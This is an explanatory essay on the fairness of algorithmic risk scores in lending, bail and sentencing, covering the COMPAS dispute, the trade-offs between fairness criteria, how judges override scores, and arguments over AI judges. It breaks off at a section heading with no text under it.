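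The other new score, FICO 10T, is due to follow in September 2028, when Classic FICO will be retired (Baynes, 2026, *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*). The dates are only targets. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, will accept both new scores from January 2027.

Lenders have switched to VantageScore quickly. By the company's own figures, its share of mortgages bundled and sold to investors rose from 5 per cent in September to more than 20 per cent in October (Rodriguez, 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*).

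Both new scores take account of recorded rent payments and of how a borrower's debts have changed over time. The Federal Reserve had suggested in 2007 that rent and utility records might help people with short credit histories. VantageScore 4.0 can also score about 33 million adults whom the FICO models cannot. Those scores may not be accurate, however, and more data will not necessarily narrow the gaps between groups. Bakker and colleagues cite research on mortgage applicants in which adding account information would have widened the gap between Black and white people. Their own figures for 2020 come from VantageScore 4.0, so adopting it will not make the gap disappear.

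The choice between scores also gives lenders a new kind of discretion. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge the same fees for a given score whether it comes from FICO or VantageScore, but the two models can score the same person very differently. Once's *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (2026) cites an executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, who described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Such a difference can save a borrower thousands of dollars. A loan originator in the same article said that people with thick credit files, like her, tend to do worse under VantageScore.

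Each model is a mechanical rule, but the price of a loan can now depend on which model the lender uses. A loan officer who checks both scores for some applicants and only one for others would revive the old complaint about thick and thin files, that staff helped white applicants more. Researchers could look for this in mortgages, because many lenders must record mortgage applicants' race. For car loans and credit cards, they would first have to find out the borrowers' race, as the Federal Reserve did using Social Security records.

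## Why a risk score cannot be fair in every sense at once

In 2016 critics said that the risk scores a company sold to criminal courts were racially biased. The company replied, much as lenders do when defending credit scores, that its forecasts were equally reliable for Black and white people. Both sides' figures were roughly right. Researchers soon proved that a score can almost never meet both sides' standards of fairness at once.

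### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Its questionnaire covers earlier arrests, work, housing, drug use and the criminal behaviour of friends and family, but not race. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

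ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with public records of new arrests. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score above 4, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a flag for higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
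| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the score had flagged. For Black defendants it was 805 out of 1,795, nearly twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score had not flagged, was much higher for white defendants than for Black ones.

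Northpointe replied by pointing to the last row, the positive predictive value (PPV). This is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and it was about the same for both races. Another reply, by Anthony Flores and colleagues, tested calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend equally often regardless of group. Calibration is stricter in one way, because it compares Black and white defendants at every score from 1 to 10, not just above a cut-off. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used ProPublica's data to confirm that COMPAS roughly passed both tests.

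Raising ProPublica's cut-off, which some critics thought was too low, did not remove the disparity. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high rating. Longer criminal records did not fully explain the difference either. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

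*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's data set contained too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting this error changes the predictive values but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

COMPAS also remains in use. Northpointe now trades as equivant, and equivant's *Let's Connect the Dots* counts corrections departments in seven states among the customers for its supervision, classification and assessment systems. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections was still using COMPAS from intake onwards in fiscal year 2025, and the Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America* lists it among the tools that American courts use before trial and at sentencing. In 2018, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* said that most of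 the 137 items on the questionnaire measured a person's needs and did not enter the risk score. The company has since released a shorter version, which *Behind-the-Scenes* advertises as more transparent.

No redesign of COMPAS could have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe, though shorter questionnaires may be easier to challenge. A New York bill, *S 10349* (LegiList), which was in committee in May 2026, would stop the state's corrections department from using artificial intelligence to assess people for parole.

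### The arithmetic behind the conflict

This is because the two groups had different base rates, meaning the share of each group that has the predicted outcome. In the Broward data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova showed how this difference affects the errors.

Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend. The score misses some of these people, at the false negative rate (FNR), and flags the rest:

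correct flags = pN × (1 − FNR)

Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong flags for every correct one:

wrong flags = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of wrong flags divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. The N cancels out, which leaves:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the first term can differ between them. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate, unless every flag is correct. A hypothetical score with a PPV of 60 per cent and an FNR of 40 per cent in both groups shows how large the difference can be.

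| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend (base rate) | 50 (50%) | 20 (20%) |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Reoffenders missed | 20 | 8 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 20 | 8 |
| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% |

In each group, two in five of the people the score flags do not reoffend. But the score flags more people in group A, because more of them reoffend, so it wrongly flags more people in that group, out of a smaller number who do not reoffend.

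A designer could equalise the false positive rates by cutting group A's to 10 per cent. If the PPV stayed at 60 per cent, the score would then miss 85 per cent of group A's reoffenders. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that a similar change would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28 to about 70 per cent.

The designer could instead let the PPV differ between the groups. If both groups had error rates of 40 per cent, the score would flag 32 harmless Bs along with 12 reoffenders. A flag would mean a 60 per cent risk for an A but only a 27 per cent risk for a B, and an official who knew this would have a reason to treat flagged As and Bs differently. Chouldechova thought accepting some difference in PPV might be the best choice in some cases, and pointed out that a separate cut-off for each group could achieve this. But separate cut-offs for Black and white defendants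 would legally be disparate treatment.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group, so that 30 per cent of the people with a score of 30 per cent reoffend.
- Reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
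- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. A short calculation shows why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If reoffenders average y and everyone else averages x, then

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Suppose each group's average risk score equals its reoffending rate, and reoffenders average 60 per cent in both groups. People who do not reoffend must then average 40 per cent in a group with a reoffending rate of 50 per cent, and 10 per cent in a group with a rate of 20 per cent. The averages for non-reoffenders can match only if the two groups reoffend at the same rate, or if all reoffenders score 100 per cent and everyone else scores zero, which means the score is always right.

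When the base rates are equal, a score can satisfy all three conditions, but not every score does. Giving everybody the same score can satisfy them, but that score would be useless for deciding between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

### Human decisions and the same arithmetic

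All of this also applies to decisions made without a computer. A parole board that denies release to prisoners it considers too dangerous has a PPV and error rates, and the same equation connects them. Kleinberg and colleagues state that their result applies equally to human decision-makers.

The conflict is therefore a poor reason to prefer people to scores. Suppose a board replaces the score in the example, but only half of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses half of the reoffenders. Its false positive rates would be 50 per cent for group A and 12.5 per cent for group B, which are both higher than the score's and further apart. If a better score were right about 80 per cent of the people it flagged and missed 20 per cent of reoffenders, the rates would be 20 and 5 per cent. Group A's rate is four times group B's in all three cases, but greater accuracy means fewer people in both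 groups are wrongly flagged.

Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which statistical tools tended to predict more accurately than professionals, and she warns against abandoning the tools because of bad headlines. Boards and judges seldom record a forecast for each person, so their critics usually cannot make a table like ProPublica's.

### When arrests misstate the base rate

The equation takes the base rates as given, but the Broward figures count arrests rather than crimes. American police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in the 2015 figures that Chouldechova quotes. Some people whom researchers count as not having reoffended have therefore committed new crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the gap between the groups' recorded base rates will be larger or smaller than the real gap.

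Suppose that 50 people in each group of the worked example really reoffend, and that police arrest all 50 in group A but only 20 of the 50 in group B. The recorded base rates are then 50 and 20 per cent, as before, and the score seems to have the same PPV in both groups. But 30 of the 80 people in group B with no new arrest also reoffended. If they are spread evenly among the 80, three of the eight apparent false positives in group B are reoffenders. The real PPV for group B is then 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent, while for group A it is still 60 per cent.

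Northpointe's kind of defence would fail here, because a flagged person from A would be less dangerous than a flagged person from B. The theorem would not justify the unequal error rates either, since the real base rates are the same. Nobody knows how much of the Broward gap arose this way. The mathematics shows that some conflict follows from the recorded rates, but not that the groups behaved differently.

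### Which measures fairness requires

If equal error rates and calibration are both requirements of fairness, almost every risk score is unfair. Some philosophers conclude instead that one of these is not a requirement. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, makes a broader case with a thought experiment about coins.

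Each person in the experiment receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50 per cent. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Hedden then supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

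| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Land heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |

The same share of coins land heads in both rooms, yet the algorithm fails ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden examines, meeting only calibration. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to even, so their results are harder to predict. Hedden infers that those ten criteria cannot be requirements of fairness, because the algorithm does not treat anyone unfairly on the basis of their room. Calibration may be a requirement, because without it the same score would mean different risks in different rooms.

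Hedden argues that a single fair algorithm with unequal error rates is enough to show that fairness does not always require equal ones. He accepts the obvious objection that rooms are unlike races, since nobody has been oppressed for being in room B and the room does not affect the coin. In another version, he randomly assigns real people to the rooms, and the algorithm still does not wrong anyone because of their room, even though their records may reflect past injustice.

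In a summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, his critics agree that fairness does not require every system to meet the criteria. They argue, though, that his reasoning does not extend to most automated decision systems now in use, and that fairness might require some of the most common ones to meet some of the criteria. They are right that his example leaves this possibility open. Even in its second version, people are assigned to rooms by chance, so the example cannot rule out a special duty towards groups whose disadvantages have shaped their records. But critics who believe in such a duty must still explain why equal error rates would fulfil it.

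A designer can equalise error rates between groups by adding mistakes in the group that has fewer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes complaints about being treated worse than others from complaints about not being treated as one should be. A harmless Black defendant whom a judge jails because of a high score can make both complaints. Flagging more harmless white defendants would answer only the complaint about unequal treatment, because he would still be in jail.

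Calibration is not enough for fairness either, as Hedden accepts. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) warns that a designer can make a score look calibrated by ignoring information, and compares this to redlining, the refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods. The lender in the thin-file example was calibrated in this sense, yet it turned away 60 reliable people. Sharad Goel's abstract *Measuring Fraud and Fairness* likewise argues that calibration gives little assurance that decisions are equitable, and that enforcing equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

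Another objection to the coin example is that nothing happens to people whose coins the algorithm mispredicts, whereas a defendant may go to jail. Hedden replies that adding consequences to the example would not make the algorithm unfair, and that any unfairness in real cases may lie in the decisions or in society rather than in the forecast. He compares the problem to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers most. A city could keep the charge and offset it by cutting poor people's taxes. But he concedes that such remedies may be politically impossible, and that a company selling a score usually has no power to adopt them. He thinks there can then be good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm.

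This reply makes a persuasive case that unequal error rates are weak evidence of a biased score, because different base rates or different numbers of borderline cases can also produce them. But the rates still measure who is harmed by the score's mistakes. Suppose judges give 18 months to everyone the invented score flags and 6 months to everyone else. Harmless people in group A will serve 4.8 extra months on average and those in group B 1.2, a difference of 3.6 months. If a flag added only 2 months instead of 12, the difference would fall to 0.6 months without any change to the score.

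## Scores that officials may overrule

Risk scores given to judges are usually advisory, meaning that the official who receives the score still makes the decision. The federal sentencing guidelines have also been advisory since 2005. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation of a score or rule, such as jailing a defendant whom a score rates as low risk. The harm or good a score does therefore depends partly on which recommendations officials override, and for whom.

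### What following the predictions might achieve

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made the best-known estimate of what courts could gain from scores in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a computer model on arrests in New York City to predict which defendants would miss court if judges released them before trial. They estimated that if the city jailed people in order of predicted risk, it could cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no rise in crime, or cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as before. "Crime" here mainly meant missing a court date, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. They thought the city could make these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

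Any such estimate is difficult because people in jail have no chance to miss court. Judges may also have jailed some of them for reasons that aren't in any database, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If so, the people they released were safer than jailed people who had the same records.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, who received similar cases more or less by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 15 miss court. The researchers let the model choose ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, because they already know which of those 90 missed court. If only 11 of the remaining 80 missed court, the model's choices would have prevented seven missed hearings, compared with three for the stricter judge, who also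 jailed ten more people.

This comparison works only for decisions to jail more people. To estimate what would happen if the model released people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to assume that those people would behave like released people with the same recorded facts. They still found gains when they assumed the jailed people were riskier.

The large figures apply to a city where the model's ranking decides who goes to jail, but the courts that adopted scores gave them to judges as advice.

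### How a neutral score can lead to unequal decisions

Suppose a score recommends jail for 30 of the 100 defendants in each of two groups, A and B, and release for the rest. Judges jail everyone the score recommends jailing, but they also jail 7 of the other 70 As and 21 of the other 70 Bs. In total, they jail 37 As and 51 Bs.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score recommends jail | 30 | 30 |
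| Score recommends release | 70 | 70 |
| Judges jail despite a release recommendation | 7 | 21 |
| Total in jail | 37 | 51 |

The recommendations have no group gap, but the decisions have a gap of 14 percentage points.

The score might still have been an improvement. If the same judges had jailed 45 As and 65 Bs before they had it, the gap would have fallen from 20 points to 14, even though overrides account for all of the remaining gap. Overrides can also make decisions fairer than the score. If a faulty score recommended jail for 20 harmless Bs and judges released exactly those 20, they would remove a bias in the score.

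### Bail in Kentucky

According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants before trial since 1976. A 2011 law required judges to consider the resulting score and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless the judge gave a reason not to.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) compared bail decisions before and after the law. Judges changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and over time the judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes by released defendants both increased. The law had no effect on racial gaps in detention once Stevenson allowed for differing trends between regions.

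That last adjustment could hide a racial disparity across the state. If judges in mostly white counties follow a lenient recommendation more readily than judges elsewhere, Black defendants will benefit less overall, even if no judge treats two people differently. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac wrote in a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society that judges do differ widely in how readily they release low-risk defendants.

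The economist Alex Albright used the same law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a forecast. Judges received the same risk predictions before and after 2011, but afterwards some scores also came with a recommendation to be lenient. In borderline cases, this recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by about half. Judges had learned nothing new about the defendants, so Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the official advice had been to release.

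Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Lenient recommendations could therefore widen the racial gap among defendants with identical scores.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s Virginia began scoring people convicted of drug offences, theft, fraud and similar nonviolent felonies. A low score brought a recommendation to keep the person out of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that the scores changed sentences but did not detectably reduce imprisonment or crime.

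An earlier version, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), reports that defendants just on the low-risk side of the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just on the other side, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of the defendants recommended for diversion. They also gave longer sentences to people with higher scores, which cancelled out the leniency overall. Over time they seemed to use the scores less.

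The score was not very informative. In an online appendix, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) calculate that it would rank a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Their machine-learning model, which used much more information, reached 59 per cent. Virginia's defendants were too similar to be easily told apart. Tools often do better in more varied populations, where it is easy to distinguish a 70-year-old leaving prison after decades from a teenager on a drug charge.

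Judges also had a reason to disregard youth, one of the score's best predictors. The score rated young defendants as riskier because young people reoffend more, but judges traditionally punish them less because they consider them less to blame. Among defendants with the same score and the same guideline recommendation, those the researchers classed as young got sentences about 23 per cent shorter. The scores still raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation, but strict compliance would also have reduced imprisonment overall, according to the 2024 article.

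Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores changed the racial gap across the state, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' relative sentence lengths. The gap grew in the courts where judges responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average, and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

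### Bail in Texas and Wisconsin

Travis County, Texas, introduced its risk assessment policy overnight, so Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, could compare cases from just before and just after the change. Release without money bail rose by 6.5 per cent and detention before trial fell by 8.5 per cent, but neither effect lasted beyond two months. Violent crime by people awaiting trial did not rise, though nonviolent crime may have. In an earlier version, Sloan and colleagues attributed the effects mainly to poor defendants, who benefit most from release without money bail. Neither version's summary reports a change in racial gaps.

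In Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai, Greiner and colleagues ran a randomised trial, the most reliable design of the four. They studied the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which rates people's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. At the first hearing, the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The researchers gave the judge the PSA's scores and recommendation in randomly chosen cases and withheld them in the rest.

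The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), used preliminary data and found that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions and did not substantially change racial differences. There were signs that it widened the gap between the sexes by making the judge more lenient towards women regardless of their risk and stricter towards men with high scores.

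A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), measured accuracy, counting cash bail as unnecessary if the person would have behaved well on a signature bond. Nobody can observe this for someone who got cash bail, but random assignment makes it possible to compare groups. Suppose that without the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 60 of 100 people, and 50 of them behave well. With the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 64 of 100, and 53 of them behave well. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond, so about three fewer of them got unnecessary cash bail when the judge had the PSA.

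In the real trial, the PSA did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following its recommendations automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, whether or not the judge saw the PSA. The PSA also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white people than for white people, so the judge's freedom to override it may have protected some non-white defendants.

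This result is compatible with the New York estimate because the two studies tested different things. The New York model was a machine-learning system, and the researchers could choose whichever cut-off gave the best results. Dane County's recommendations had a fixed severity, so they could be bad even if the forecasts behind them were accurate. The 2020 analysis suggested that they were too harsh unless the county placed great weight on preventing missed hearings and new crimes.

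The Wisconsin trial compared cases with and without the PSA, so its results do not show whether the judge's interest in the scores faded, as it did in Kentucky, Virginia and apparently Texas. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider literature and concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Advisory scores have achieved far less than the promised 41.9 per cent.

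### What judges use a score for

Judges may face public anger when someone they release commits a serious crime, but they seldom hear about it when they jail a harmless person. Many Virginia judges mentioned this imbalance in interviews with Stevenson and Doleac. It may explain why sex offenders' sentences became shorter on average under a Virginia score that could only authorise longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically when they were lenient, much as Albright argues for Kentucky.

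*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four courts, describes judges using risk scores strategically. Their concern for the legitimacy of their decisions affected how they used the scores. If judges cite a score only when it suits them, it will have little effect on their decisions but may make those decisions harder to criticise.

Local habits can also lead judges to disregard official advice. *Judging Risk* cites a federal court's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, did not follow the pretrial office's release recommendations up to 66 per cent of the time. The court held the county's cash bail system unconstitutional, partly because the decisions were arbitrary in practice.

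### Overrides in lending

When a lender uses a scorecard with a cut-off, staff can override it by approving an applicant who scored below the cut-off or refusing one who met it. Either kind of override can break fair-lending law if it depends on race, even if the scorecard itself is lawful.

The federal banking agencies' *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009) tell examiners to treat a high rate of overrides as a warning sign of discrimination. Deposit Guaranty National Bank in Mississippi settled a 1999 Justice Department lawsuit alleging that it let employees override credit scores in ways that hurt Black applicants for home-improvement loans.

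Lenders are easier to check than judges. When staff approve an applicant who scored below the cut-off, the lender learns within a few years whether the borrower repaid. If Black borrowers approved this way repay much more reliably than white ones, staff were probably demanding more from Black applicants. Refusals of applicants who scored above the cut-off are harder to assess because they leave no repayment record.

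### Prejudice or correction

Critics of overrides think they bring back the prejudice that a score was meant to remove, while defenders think they let officials correct the score's mistakes. There is some good evidence for each view.

The best evidence that officials can correct faulty scores comes from child welfare. The Talking Machines, a research digest, summarises a study of workers who decided which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A software glitch had given some reports the wrong score, and the workers were less likely to follow those scores. The racial and socioeconomic disparities in their decisions were also substantially smaller than those the algorithm would have produced alone. The study is unusually informative because the glitch let researchers identify wrong scores without relying on the workers' opinion.

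The evidence from Kentucky and Virginia supports the critics better. Unequal treatment at the same score does not by itself prove prejudice, since one group might be riskier than its scores suggest. Black borrowers, for example, fell behind on debts more often than white borrowers with the same credit score. Stevenson and Doleac tested this explanation in Virginia. Among defendants with the same risk score and guideline recommendation, sentenced by the same judge, Black defendants got sentences about 12 per cent longer. The difference stayed at about 12 per cent when the researchers also adjusted for their own machine-learning score, which used race and many more facts about each person's record. It should have shrunk if judges had only been reacting to risk that the official score missed.

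This makes it much less likely that the judges were correcting the forecast, although they may have noticed something relevant that neither score contained. Their leniency towards the young doesn't fit either view, because a judge can accept that a nineteen-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves less punishment.

To tell the explanations apart, courts would need to record the defendant's race, each recommendation, the decision, the judge's reason and what happened afterwards. Lenient overrides are easier to assess, because if the score recommends jail but the judge releases the person, researchers can see whether the person was rearrested. Harsh overrides require comparing judges who are assigned cases at random.

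Suppose two judges each hear 100 similar defendants whom the score recommends for release. One jails 10 of them, and police later rearrest 9 of the 90 she releases. The other jails 30, and police rearrest 7 of the 70 he releases. If he jails everyone she would have jailed, two of the 20 additional people he jails would have been rearrested if released. That 10 per cent rate is the same as the rate among the people he released, so he has shown no skill at identifying dangerous defendants. If police had rearrested only 1 of his 70, the figure for the additional 20 would have been eight, or 40 per cent, which would show that his overrides were identifying higher-risk defendants.

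Researchers could repeat this calculation for each race. If the additional Black prisoners would have been much safer to release than the additional white ones, the judge was jailing Black defendants on weaker grounds. The result would still depend on whether police rearrest equally dangerous Black and white people equally often.

Courts would also have to keep a record of the score's original recommendation. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) found that personal, professional and organisational pressures lead the pretrial officers who administer risk assessments to override recommendations too, which is another case of displaced discretion. If the file contains only the officer's amended recommendation, a judge who follows it will appear to be following the score.

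## The argument that AI judges will be more impartial

Judges who are allowed to overrule a risk score can treat Black and white defendants with the same score differently, as some did in Kentucky. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argued that if an AI system became good enough, courts should let it decide cases itself instead of advising a human. He wrote that this might avoid prejudices about race, sex or class, as well as favouritism towards good-looking people, lawyers who gave money to the judge's election campaign, or whoever controls the judge's next promotion.

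An AI judge is an AI system that decides a dispute or a person's case, or recommends a decision. The main candidates today are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can read a case file and write an opinion.

Volokh proposed testing an AI judge in a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of folklore who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten average judges write opinions on the same cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, then decides which opinions are persuasive without knowing who wrote them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average judge. Volokh would first have it draft opinions for human judges and later "promote" it, as a law firm makes an associate a partner once nobody needs to check every draft. He accepted that promoting it in American courts would require a constitutional amendment.

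Volokh also thought an AI judge might pick up prejudices of its own. If it learned from trials that convicted 95 per cent of Black defendants and 75 per cent of white ones, it might copy the difference. Developers could guard against this by programming the system to ignore race and by vetting the cases it learns from. They could also regularly test it with pairs of cases that differ only in someone's race or sex. He asked only whether AI judges "are at least as fair as human judges", not whether they are perfect.

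*Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues more cautiously that algorithms in general could make discrimination much easier to prove, because investigators can examine the whole decision process, but only if the law imposes the right requirements.

*I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026), a half-joking article on the British media-law blog Inforrm, makes a bolder case. It cites a famous study in which judges granted parole far more often just after lunch, and points out that an AI judge does not get hungry. Critics of that study replied that the order of the cases was not random. The article answers the objection that AI is biased by saying that only 1.6 per cent of judges are Black, up from 1.4 per cent ten years ago, whereas an AI system "can be trained on every perspective we choose to give it". But the make-up of the bench is a poor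 guide to its decisions. Cassia Spohn found that Black and white judges alike sentenced Black defendants more harshly.

In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat suggests first using AI judges in minor cases where all parties consent. He was contesting a traffic ticket at the time and would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot".

### Where AI decides and where it advises

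In the best-documented court uses as of late 2026, a human judge still issues the decision. Courts in Shenzhen, China, have used an AI system in more than 600,000 cases since June 2024, according to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), from the business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai). The official principle is that only judges can bear responsibility for a judgment.

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes Chinese software that finds similar past cases and drafts judgments, and local experiments with "robojudges". Brazil has the world's highest rate of litigation, and its courts are building their own language-model systems to handle the caseload. Brazilian rules forbid some uses, such as predicting from personality traits whether someone will reoffend, and require safeguards for others. American courts have been more cautious, partly because of their experience with risk scores.

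Some judges have started using AI without waiting for official systems. Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law that he already knew and put the paragraph in his judgment, according to Avery (2026) in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*. Surveys suggest that most American federal judges now use AI tools in some way, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, use the term "simulated judgments" for opinions that a language model helps to write while the human judge keeps control of the decision. N. V. Anjaria, an Indian Supreme Court judge, made the same distinction in September, saying that AI could assist but "cannot be the decision-maker",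 according to IANS's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026).

Datzov writes in *AI Jurisprudence* (2024) that courts around the world have begun to adopt automated adjudicators. Posner expects AI to catch on first in private arbitration, where it could make rulings much cheaper and faster, and he points to a platform built by the American Arbitration Association. The association launched its AI arbitrator in late 2025 for construction disputes that need no hearing, and a human arbitrator still reviewed each draft award.

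Albania seemed to go furthest when its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister in September 2025 and promised that it would rid public contracts of corruption. But when Rama presented a new purchasing system in November 2026, he said technology would support every step while people would still make the decisions, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency. Diella's part was to introduce the system in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

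In September, the economy minister said the government aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. In October, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported her as saying that its use would begin "within the autumn". On either timetable, Diella would have held the title of minister for at least a year before AI was regularly used in awarding contracts.

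A judge can sign an order without having made the decision in it. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026) reports that an American court ruled that judicial immunity protects a judge whom a litigant accused of "relying wholly" on AI in an order. If judges nearly always sign what the software drafts, the software is in practice deciding the cases. Courts could check whether this is happening by recording how often judges change a draft's outcome.

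### The premises of the argument

The claim that AI judges will be more impartial than people rests on five premises:

1. Human judges are inconsistent and biased.
2. An AI judge treats like cases alike.
3. Treating like cases alike reduces bias against groups.
4. The discretion taken from judges does not return somewhere else.
5. Any bias that remains can be found and corrected.

Volokh does not need all of these claims to be completely true, because he asks only that AI judges be no worse than human ones. If their consistent decisions are unfair to a group, good testing and correction could also make up for that. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether somebody will test AI judges and have the power to act on the results.

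Even an impartial AI judge might lack authority. Avery calls bias an "easy" problem because people can at least imagine remedies. His "hard" problem is whether law made by a machine can be as legitimate as law that people have deliberated over. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* disputes the common assumption that replacing a judge changes nothing important if the outcomes and reasons stay the same. Volokh concedes that public hostility to AI judges could be reason enough to reject them. But that hostility may be weakest among the people with the most reason to distrust the existing courts. Ferrari and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Black participants rated judges' use of AI as more legitimate and procedurally fair than white and Hispanic participants did.

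### Human inconsistency and bias

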